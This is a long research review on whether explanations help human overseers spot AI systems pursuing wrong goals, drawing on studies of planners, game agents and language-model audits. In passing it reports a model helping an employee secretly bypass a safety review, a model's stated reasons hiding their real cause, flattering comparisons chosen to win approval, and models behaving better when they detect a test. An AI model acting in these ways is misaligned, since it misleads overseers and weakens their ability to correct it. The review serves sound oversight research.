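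The 99 online participants each received a list of prices to treat as their own priorities, such as $1 per second of travel. They then judged three routes, each on a different map, by saying whether the route was the best available for them and how confident they were. In 24 of the 48 scenarios, the route was the best at the participant's prices, and in the other 24, the planner had used randomly drawn weights that conflicted with those prices. Everyone saw the map, the route and its three expected totals, and 50 people also saw contrastive explanations, which compared the route with one to three alternatives.

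### How much detection improved

Sukkerd and colleagues report the results as a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. If $E$ is 1 for people who saw explanations and $M$ is 1 for misaligned plans (both are otherwise 0), the fitted equation is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.75 + 1.34\,E - 1.01\,M$$

For a misaligned plan without an explanation, the log-odds are −0.26, so $p = 1/(1+e^{0.26})$, or about 44%. Treating a correct "no" as a hit and a wrong "no" as a false alarm gives the following figures for a typical participant and scenario:

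| | Misaligned plans judged correctly | Aligned plans judged correctly | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route and its totals only | 44% | 68% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With contrastive explanations | 75% | 89% | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Without explanations, people could barely tell misaligned plans from aligned ones, and they missed more than half of the misaligned ones. They were also as confident about the misaligned plans as about the aligned ones. With explanations, they caught three quarters of the misaligned plans and rejected far fewer aligned ones. If 10 of 100 plans were misaligned, these rates imply that explanations would raise the share of flagged plans that are misaligned from about 13% to 43%.

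People with explanations had 3.8 times the odds of being correct ($e^{1.34}$), which Sukkerd and colleagues describe in their discussion as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct. The probability of being correct was about 1.7 times as high with explanations for misaligned plans and 1.3 times as high for aligned ones. The effect is still large. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.03 to 7.12, and even at the lower end, with the other coefficients held fixed, people with explanations would catch 61% of misaligned plans, with a $d'$ of about 1.2.

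The constant criterion $c$ is only weak evidence against a general rise in suspicion. Such a rise would improve judgments of misaligned plans and worsen judgments of aligned ones, but the regression couldn't have shown this because it adds the same 1.34 for both kinds of plan. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether the benefit differed between the two kinds and found no significant difference, but 297 answers are few for such a test.

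Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and most of the increase seems to have been justified. On a combined score from −4 to 4, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, the fitted average for misaligned plans rose from about −0.2 to 1.5.

### Why the comparisons worked

A planner that minimizes its weighted cost rejects a route $\pi'$ in favour of its chosen route $\pi^*$ only if

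$$\sum_i k_i\,\big[J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi^*)\big] \ge 0$$

Overseers can put their own weights into the same sum. If the result is negative, the robot's route isn't the best one for them. In Garlan's example, leaving intrusiveness aside, the robot spends an extra 60 seconds to avoid 0.2 expected collisions. At $1 per second and $200 per collision, that means paying $60 to save $40, so the overseer should object. Above $300 per collision, the robot's choice is right.

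Participants could do this calculation because they knew the exact dollar value of each of their priorities, and a qualification test had screened out people who couldn't apply a price list. The figures were reliable because the contrasts came from the planner's actual objective and its own model of the building.

A very patient person might have worked out other routes from the map without explanations, but the explanations reduced the task to a few sums. No group saw the alternatives and their figures without the sentence about what was "not worth" it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the stated reason from that of the figures. The figures probably account for most of the benefit, since people don't need the stated reason to do the sums.

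Another advantage over heatmaps and concept scores is that participants didn't need to suspect a particular problem. The software tried to improve each objective in turn, so it could expose too much weight on collisions even if the overseer had never considered it. This depends on the list of objectives being complete. If a planner also pursued an unlisted objective, it might reject a route that was better on every listed one. That would look very suspicious, but software that searched with the planner's full objective might never find the route.

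The method also can't expose wrong priorities until they lead to a worse plan. If the wrong weights produce the route the overseer would have chosen, no alternative is better by the overseer's weights, so the comparisons don't reveal the problem. Similarly, on its training levels, the CoinRun agent's wrong goal still led it to the coin.

### When people don't know their own priorities

Few overseers could say how many seconds a collision is worth. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) studies how to efficiently test whether an agent's values match a person's, whether the person can state those values or knows them only implicitly. In the implicit case, the test must be built from the person's preferences between options, and it is only approximate. The paper's biggest assumption is that the person's values are a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. The delivery robot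 satisfied that assumption by design.

Comparisons might help people work out what they want. *RADAR-X*, an interface for planning software, lets users propose alternatives to a suggested plan. It then infers unstated preferences from their proposals and revises the plan.

However, people's preferences can shift with the options they are shown. In the decoy effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two changes which of those two people prefer. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Eickhoff in which people rated an irrelevant document as more relevant when it was shown beside a distinctly worse one. An overseer with vague priorities might come to like a mediocre route in the same way. An overseer with a list of how much each factor counts is better protected, because a route's total score doesn't depend on the other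 routes shown.

### Flattering alternatives

If the delivery robot's route were compared with one that was slower, riskier and more intrusive, every term in the sum above would be positive, so the robot's route would win with any positive weights. The comparison would be true but would give no evidence about the robot's priorities. A developer who wants quick approvals, or a model that was rewarded in training for getting them, would have an incentive to use such comparisons. Requiring Pareto-optimal alternatives rules them out.

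Explanations can flatter a decision without anyone intending it. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, designed contrastive explanations for people who supervise a ship's collision avoidance system. The system minimizes a sum of costs $f$ in a situation $S$, much as the delivery robot does. To explain why it chose manoeuvre $\tau^*$ over $\tau'$, the software may use only the costs in the set

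$$F_{\text{exp}} = \{\, f : f(S,\tau^*) < f(S,\tau') \,\}$$

The display mentions only the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage over the rejected one. The delivery robot's explanation would therefore mention the lower risk or the lower intrusiveness, but not the lost minute. An overseer who cared mostly about time would not see the figure they needed.

Four experienced ship's officers tried the system in four simulated encounters each. They generally liked the explanations but were less sure that the information was enough to accept or decline a manoeuvre. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter with several ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose an alternative that broke a collision-avoidance rule. The study had no comparison group and no deliberately misaligned system, so it can't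 show whether the explanations help people detect wrong priorities.

Three of the officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, which would at least stop the system from choosing a flattering one. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives another reason to let people choose, since the alternative they pick points to the part of the system they don't understand. Garlan describes an extension of the delivery robot that gives the user this choice. The user asks why the robot didn't take a certain route, and the planner solves the problem again with that route as a constraint and explains the consequences.

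But people can ask only about alternatives they have thought of. Using both approaches seems better than using either alone. A fixed rule would generate an alternative for each objective, and the overseer could then ask about others. One of the officers suggested a similar design, in which the system would offer an initial alternative that the supervisor could replace.

It also matters that nobody can change the rule after seeing the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional lender who tells a rejected applicant that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Hinns and colleagues found that such selection is very hard to detect, sometimes even for an auditor with full access to the procedure,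 because so many valid explanations exist. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards. The choice of a foil leaves similar room for selection, so the same advice probably applies.

### When the foil is a likely human answer

The foil can also be a prediction of what the person would have decided without help. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model on people's unaided answers and used its predictions as foils. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The AI suggested pilates for a 62-year-old who wanted muscle and flexibility, and the display presented resistance training as the choice many people would make. The explanation was that resistance training might build more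 muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

Other participants saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice alone, a contrast with a random exercise, or a contrast with their own earlier answer, and some had no AI help. The main aim was to test whether people learned to make better choices. On later questions without AI, people who had seen contrasts with a likely answer got 47% right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had never had AI help.

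Contrasting the AI's answer with another answer didn't make people better at rejecting its mistakes. They followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either an ordinary explanation or a contrast with a likely answer, and 59% of the time with a contrast with an answer they had already given. Across the groups with AI help, people got only 14% of the questions right when its suggestion was wrong, while people without AI got 29% of the same questions right.

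This may be because the right answer was missing from the comparison when the simulated AI was wrong. The AI suggested the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose, and the predicted foil was the next most likely wrong answer. Participants were therefore comparing two poor options, and it was reasonable to take the better one. Buçinca and colleagues offer this explanation and suggest testing foils that are better than the AI's choice. The study doesn't test misalignment, because the AI's mistakes were bad recommendations rather than signs of a wrong objective. But it suggests that seeing a foil can help people learn about a task without helping them notice when the AI is wrong.

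### What a contrast leaves out

Some agents store their goals and beliefs explicitly, so we can see exactly what a contrastive explanation leaves out. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions from a tree of goals and ways to achieve them. A full explanation of an action lists the relevant goals, beliefs and preferences, while a contrastive one includes only those that distinguish the action from the rejected alternative.

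In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee and the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine isn't in her office. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the contrastive explanation keeps only two parts, that the agent had a card and that it preferred using its own. In random trees, full explanations could get very long, but the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one had more than ten parts.

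Winikoff's method keeps contrastive explanations short by removing every goal that the action and the rejected alternative both serve, which is a problem for anyone looking for a wrong goal. Every action in the tree serves the top goal, so a contrastive explanation can never mention it. The delivery robot's comparisons avoided this problem because the alternatives differed on the objectives whose weights were in doubt.

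Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, using scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Among the 104 participants whose answers he analysed, those who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, the contrastive group was also more confident that the system had done the right thing. In two other scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident than people who saw none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complicated.

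When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. One scenario where they preferred the full explanation involved flipping a pancake. The contrastive explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff suggests participants may not have seen tossing it as a likely alternative.

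The systems in these scenarios were trustworthy, so higher trust was a good result. The study can't show whether contrastive explanations would lower trust in an agent with the wrong goal, as an overseer would need them to.

### Beyond planners with written objectives

The success with the delivery robot is harder to repeat with a language model agent, which usually has no written list of weighted objectives. Such an agent can answer "why this rather than that?", but the consequences it mentions may not be the ones that determined its choice. An overseer could still use part of the method, because the calculations in the robot experiment needed only the consequences of each option and the overseer's own priorities. A separate simulator or forecasting tool could supply the alternatives and their consequences without relying on the agent's account of itself.

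## Does showing what would have changed the decision expose its real cause?

An overseer who can't read a system's objective can still ask what would have changed its decision. The answer can be a statement, such as "The agent would have turned back if the coin had been behind it", or an experiment in which the overseer moves the coin and runs the agent again. Researchers call both "counterfactual explanations". With a statement, the overseer has to trust that it's true and work out what it implies about the agent's rule. Running the experiment shows the result directly, but the overseer first has to think of the change.

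Nearly all studies with human participants tested statements, or pictures that serve the same purpose. In the most thorough recent work on experiments, AI agents ran them.

### Pictures of the world an agent expected

The largest benefit comes from Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained agents to make coffee in a small grid world, following made-up recipes with ingredients such as lava. This type of agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. Singh and colleagues added a second network that makes the prediction backwards:

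$$\text{forward: } \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{reverse: } \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The user names the action they wanted, and the reverse model generates a picture of the world in which the agent would have taken that action.

After training the agents, the researchers altered the grid world to make them fail, and asked 70 people what had changed. Everyone watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. To answer, participants picked one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

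| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The case in the first row is the closest to an agent relying on a wrong cue, because the agent depended on the missing object even though it had nothing to do with making coffee. Without the pictures, only 1 of 33 people identified the cause, fewer than if they had guessed, presumably because they looked for something that mattered to the recipe. The pictures raised this to 10 of 37, but most people still missed the cause.

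Singh and colleagues trained each agent on one fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. The picture of what the agent expected therefore probably looked much like the original layout, which the comparison group never saw. Showing participants a photograph of the original layout might have helped them just as much. Every agent in the study also failed, and participants knew that someone had tampered with the environment, so the study could not measure false alarms.

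### Telling agents apart

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), non-experts had to work out which of two agents playing the video game Space Invaders was flawed. The flawed agent couldn't see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. The explanations were altered screens on which the agent would supposedly have acted differently. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) say in *GANterfactual-RL* that these explanations helped people find the flawed agent. They think the clue was that other objects often changed in the altered screens but the cannon didn't.

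A similar clue could expose the CoinRun agent, but a single altered level wouldn't be enough. If an overseer looked at many altered levels on which the agent would have turned back, and the coin was in the same place in all of them, they might wonder whether the coin mattered.

When Huber and colleagues fed altered Space Invaders screens back to the agents, only 17% to 18% of the screens produced the action they were supposed to. The screens still pointed to the right conclusion, probably because the method tends to leave irrelevant objects unchanged, but an overseer couldn't rely on that.

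Huber and colleagues' own method is based on software that turns horses into zebras in photographs. A network $G$ learns to turn a screen $s$ into a similar screen $G(s,a')$ on which the agent chooses a different action $a'$. Training also rewards the network for making realistic screens and for converting them back into the originals. For three agents that played Pacman, between 46% and 59% of the altered screens changed the action as intended, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method.

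One of the three agents learned from the game's normal points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another got points only for eating power pills, and the third got points for each step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five screens and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. Huber and colleagues analysed the answers of 81 people. On average, participants judged 0.8 of the three agents correctly without explanations, 1.18 with the older kind of explanation and 1.65 with the new kind.

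This is evidence that counterfactuals can help people infer an agent's goals. However, neither kind helped in the next task, in which people chose which agent should play for them if they wanted points, and which if they wanted to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts. An overseer who has identified a system's goal may similarly fail to see what that goal will lead to.

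Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, point out another problem with small changes to a picture, which is that two states can look alike but be many moves apart. Their method searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose the action the user asked about. It prefers sequences with a low cost:

$$\text{cost} = w_1\,n + w_2\,(1 - p) + w_3\,(1 - q)$$

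Here $n$ is the number of actions, scaled between 0 and 1, $p$ is the probability that the agent itself would take them, and $q$ is the probability that they lead to a state where it chooses the action in question. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of each.

A study of 121 people tested this with a simple game about shooting a dragon. One agent avoided expensive actions and walked around walls, while the other knocked walls down to finish sooner. People who saw these counterfactuals correctly predicted 76% of the agents' actions, compared with 71% for people who saw the kind Huber and colleagues had developed. But when asked which agent to use to keep costs down, or to finish quickly, they chose correctly only 53% and 59% of the time respectively. The difference wasn't significant, and guessing would give 50%. Every group saw explanations, so it's unclear whether either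 kind helped.

The agents in this game differed in how they weighed cost against time, much like the delivery robots whose wrong priorities people detected fairly well. People probably did better with the robots because the robots' explanations included each route's time and collisions. The dragon game's explanations showed boards on which the agent would have acted differently, so people had to infer its priorities.

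### House prices and drink-driving

Counterfactuals for tables of data are usually sentences, like the one about the loan applicant's income. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether it helps to give a range instead of a single value. They randomly assigned 236 people to see no explanation of an AI's house price predictions, scores for how much each feature contributed to the predicted price, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range. The counterfactuals described what would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000.

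For the first 20 houses, people saw the AI's prediction, plus an explanation if their group received one, and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't significant. For the next 20, people estimated both the AI's prediction and the true price without first seeing the prediction or an explanation. None of the explanations made a detectable difference to either estimate.

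People then chose whether to rely on the AI or themselves for each of 30 more houses. When all the information about a house was visible, the interval group relied on the AI more often than the group without explanations. This was probably sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the interval group had become more willing to rely on the AI without becoming measurably better at predicting it, which would have been dangerous if the AI had been misaligned.

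Psychologists have also compared counterfactual and causal explanations with the same content. In four experiments, each with 173 to 186 people, participants studied 16 decisions by an app that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. Some read, for example, that an empty stomach would have put a driver over the limit, and others read that he was under it because his stomach was full. Other groups saw the same numbers relabelled as facts about unfamiliar chemicals.

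When people then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases, they got 66% right for drivers and 56% for chemicals. The kind of explanation made no difference. When people instead decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app somewhat more often, because they did better on the safe cases. People who had read causal explanations did better on the unsafe cases.

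The last two experiments come closer to misalignment, because the psychologists reversed all the app's decisions and explanations. It now cleared people to drive because they had drunk on an empty stomach. People found these explanations much less helpful for drivers than for chemicals, so they probably noticed that something was wrong. Yet after 16 examples, they correctly predicted only 42% of the app's decisions about drivers, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have predicted what a sensible app would decide. Counterfactuals again did no better than causal explanations. People's knowledge of alcohol apparently helped them object to the app's rule but made it harder to learn. The cases were all close to the legal limit, though, which made both the errors and the rule harder to spot.

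### Reading too much into a true statement

A counterfactual can be true and still give people a false belief about the cause. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people and two simple models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. One explanation stated that a patient would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30. A reader may easily conclude that these are the two most important factors, but the explanation doesn't show that.

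Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a counterfactual, a chart of feature importance, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, and the model itself. For each, they judged one claim that the explanation settled and one that it didn't, for which the correct answer was that they couldn't tell. People understood the chart and the map best, but were more likely to read things into them that weren't there. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading. With all four, people found it harder to recognize what an explanation left out than what it contained, and those who read too much into one tended to be overconfident.

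The explanations in this study were all accurate, so a more faithful method wouldn't have solved the problem. The refused loan applicant could make the same kind of mistake by concluding from the counterfactual about income that the lender cares mainly about income. For an overseer, that mistake is worse than confusion, because the overseer would stop looking for the faulty rule. A note that other changes would also have reversed the decision might help, but the study didn't test one.

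### What people prefer

People's opinions of counterfactuals don't match these results well. With the pictures, Singh and colleagues' participants were more satisfied and trusting, and found the task less demanding. Huber and colleagues' participants understood the Pacman agents better with the new counterfactuals but weren't more satisfied, and some complained about visual glitches. In the first drink-driving experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, though they were no better at predicting the app after reading them.

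The kind of explanation people prefer also depends on the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about explanations of smart-home devices. Participants favoured causal explanations for their simpler language and when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. Knowing how to get a lamp to turn off is useful to a resident, but an overseer needs to know whether the rule that turned it on is the right one.

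### Changing the input and running the model again

An experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the overseer doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. Karvonen and colleagues automated such experiments for language models. They judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour when the input changes. This standard is practical because anyone who can run the model can check such a prediction, whereas the true cause of the model's behaviour is usually unknown.

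Their system, called CHIVE (for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
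3. The investigator edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model applies the same question to each. For the most thorough investigations, it does this about 10 to 15 times, partly to rule out rival explanations.
4. A judge model scores how well the results support the investigator's conclusion.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, as if "max" were the highest possible result. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left everything else alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30:

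$$\hat p_{\text{renamed}} - \hat p_{\text{original}} = \tfrac{1}{30} - \tfrac{26}{30} \approx -0.83$$

With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 0.13, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. By Woodward's test, the names are a cause of the error, because setting them from outside changed how often it occurred. Other edits narrowed down the explanation:

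| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original: "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Original names, without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment on what they really do | 73% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

The main cause of the error was a pair of names that suggest the limits of a range. The surrounding code didn't cause it, since the error was just as common without that code. Reluctance to mention a bug doesn't explain it alone either, because Gemma often made the error even when asked to find one. A single counterfactual about "a" and "b" would have been true but much less informative.

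This was an ordinary error, but the same method can be used to examine more worrying behaviour. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a line in the model's instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". An overseer who knew only that the model had helped might have suspected a much deeper problem or blamed the employee's wording.

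Experiments can also contradict a model's own account. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning text gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The stated reason left out the most important cause, which was the show's position on the list.

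### Can white-box tools replace the experiment?

Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test whether white-box tools help an AI agent predict the effect of an edit. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation with Gemma and a description of an edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted this claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15.

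The predictor could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes those activations in ordinary sentences; or a sparse autoencoder. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

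| What the predictor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped the predictor, even when it could use them more often or when another AI system spent a night improving the prompts. They didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, scoring 0.654 instead of 0.793.

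The reason seems to be that the readouts described the relevant parts of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge model checked the natural-language readouts that the predictor had selected for 479 true claims, and found only 3 claims (0.6%) where the readouts stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

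The readouts sometimes misled the predictor, and in one case it did better with the conversation alone. Gemma had looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name was the default value for a different tool elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the readouts contained many references to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because it was famous.

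Overall, the natural-language readouts made the predictor less likely to predict that an edit mattered, but did not change its ability to tell causes from non-causes. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. If each prediction that an edit mattered counts as a flag, $d'$ (sensitivity) stayed at roughly 1.2 while the criterion (threshold) rose from about 0 to 0.27.

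This doesn't rule out white-box tools in general. The predictors could only read internal values, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. In Pando, gradient-based methods did help when the model's own reasons were false or missing. The predictors were also AI agents, and a person might use the readouts differently, but the readouts contained no causal statements for a person to find.

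Training a model to explain itself didn't reliably solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to report what caused their behaviour and which edits would change it. The explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. An overseer who receives a counterfactual from the system itself should therefore test it by making the edit, when possible, before believing it.

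### Choosing what to change

Even a perfectly measured counterfactual shows only what would have changed one decision. Renaming "max" and "min" fixed an error in one script. That is some reason to expect similar errors with similar names, but it doesn't reveal a general rule. An overseer would need to see a pattern across many different situations to find a wrong goal.

Several counterfactuals can also be true at once. Renaming either parameter alone removed most of Gemma's errors, so someone who tested only one might have attributed the errors to that name and missed that they depended mainly on the pair. A test can also miss a forbidden cue that the model did use. If a permitted cue would lead to the same decision, removing the forbidden one changes nothing, and the model appears not to have used it. Testing changes in combination helps with both problems, but the number of combinations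 grows quickly.

Someone also has to decide what to test, and Karvonen and colleagues are optimistic about this. They gave language models descriptions of four puzzling behaviours from earlier research, leaving out the causes that white-box tools had suggested. For each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. Coming up with the right hypothesis was a major difficulty in AuditBench, but the agent there had to discover the behaviour as well as explain it, while these models started from a description of something odd. The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training would not have given them such a starting point.

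Small samples also tend to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a thousand responses, a sample of 30 will contain no examples about 97% of the time. CHIVE skips behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, since small samples can't measure it reliably. This threshold is reasonable for studying common quirks, but an overseer may care most about rare, serious actions.

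An overseer could choose which details to edit by how worrying it would be if the decision depended on them, instead of by what looks surprising. For an agent that manages servers, the overseer could routinely change whether logging is on, who benefits from the decision, or whether the instructions mention a shutdown. These edits could reveal that the decision depends on the wrong thing even when the original decision looked fine. They would work only for wrong aims that someone had thought of, but the overseer wouldn't need to suspect any particular decision.

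Editing the prompt may also make it look like a test. If the model detects this and behaves better as a result, the result shows how the model behaves under testing rather than what caused the original decision. An overseer can try to make the edited prompt look more natural, but this may change other things that affect the decision. Karvonen and colleagues give unspoken awareness of being tested as an example of a cause with no clean counterfactual.

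## Can people tell which goal an agent is pursuing?

An overseer who knows what caused one decision may still not know what the system is trying to achieve. A direct way to test whether explanations help is to train agents to pursue different goals, explain their decisions to people, and ask which goal each agent has. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind using the video game Ms. Pacman (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning). One of the agents had a perverse goal, so the study is one of the closest tests so far of whether people can spot a wrong goal.

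### Four agents and four explanations

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained a separate agent on each of four rewards:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost |
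| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The last agent does best by dying as soon as possible, so it should head for the ghosts, except when they are blue and can't kill it.

The 100 participants saw a still from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and picked one of the four goals. There were four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the same agent acting in a similar situation in the past
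- a reward forecast, which was a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps, with a one-sentence summary by a language model
- a description of the agent's next move
- a saliency map for that move

Everyone answered four questions with each kind of explanation. The researchers paired every still with all four agents, so the still gave no clue to the goal. Without an explanation, people could only have guessed, with a 25% chance of being right.

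They were right 53.0% of the time with the video, 34.9% with the reward forecast, 28.7% with the next move and 22.5% with the saliency map. The poor result for the next move isn't surprising, because agents with different goals often make the same move. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same study in more detail, reports that agents shared a best move on 9 of the 20 stills. A video shows a series of moves, which is less likely to fit several goals.

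### Finding the agent trained to die

Overall accuracy isn't what an overseer would care about most. Mistaking an agent that eats dots for one that eats pills is fairly harmless compared with failing to notice that an agent is trying to get killed. Towers gives the number of times people chose each goal for each agent, from which one can work out a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the lose-a-life agent:

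| Explanation | Lose-a-life agent recognized | Other agents mistaken for it | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward forecast | 51% | 8% | 1.4 |
| Video | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Next move | 26% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Saliency map | 16% | 20% | −0.1 |

By this measure the reward forecast did at least as well as the video, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The lose-a-life agent was the only one that expected negative rewards, so people could identify it just by noticing that the chart went below zero. But for the other three agents, they had to work out which goal would lead to rewards of a certain size and frequency, and they were right only about 30% of the time.

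The sign of the rewards was a lucky clue. Agents of this type normally estimate a single number, the total future reward $Q$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The forecast comes from a modified network that estimates each term separately:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big] = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^i R_{t+i}\big]$$

Here $R_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps from now, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of +1 for losing a life would have produced much the same behaviour. The agent would still have hurried because of $\gamma$, but its forecast would have been positive like the others.

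Reward forecasts may also fail to reveal goal misgeneralization. The lose-a-life agent received rewards for the wrong goal, while the CoinRun agent received rewards for the right goal but learned the wrong one. On a training level, where the coin is at the right-hand end, a CoinRun agent's forecast would correctly show a reward there. If the coin were somewhere else and the forecast still showed a reward at the end, that would be a useful warning, but the Pacman study doesn't test this.

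With the video, people who failed to recognize the lose-a-life agent mostly thought it was after pills and ghosts (28 answers) or trying to survive (21). An agent that runs at a ghost can look as if it's hunting, and one that avoids blue ghosts can look cautious. One participant asked about an agent in the videos, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" A short clip often doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or has made an ordinary error. The agents also sometimes played badly by the standards of their own goals, which made the two harder to tell apart.

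People also seemed reluctant to believe that an agent was trying to die. Across all four explanations, they chose "lose a life" in 19% of their answers, although it was correct in 25%. Overseers would probably be even more reluctant, since they have no reason to expect that a quarter of their systems have perverse goals.

### Were the saliency maps misleading or just uninformative?

With the saliency maps, people's most common answer was wrong for every agent. For example, they gave eating dots as the goal in 37 of 100 answers about the lose-a-life agent, and the correct goal in only 16. Towers and colleagues suggest that people consistently misread a map when the features they think matter for a goal differ from the ones the network uses. This is plausible because a ghost matters both to an agent that flees from it and to one that runs towards it, so people who see the ghost highlighted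 have to guess the goal from their own idea of the game.

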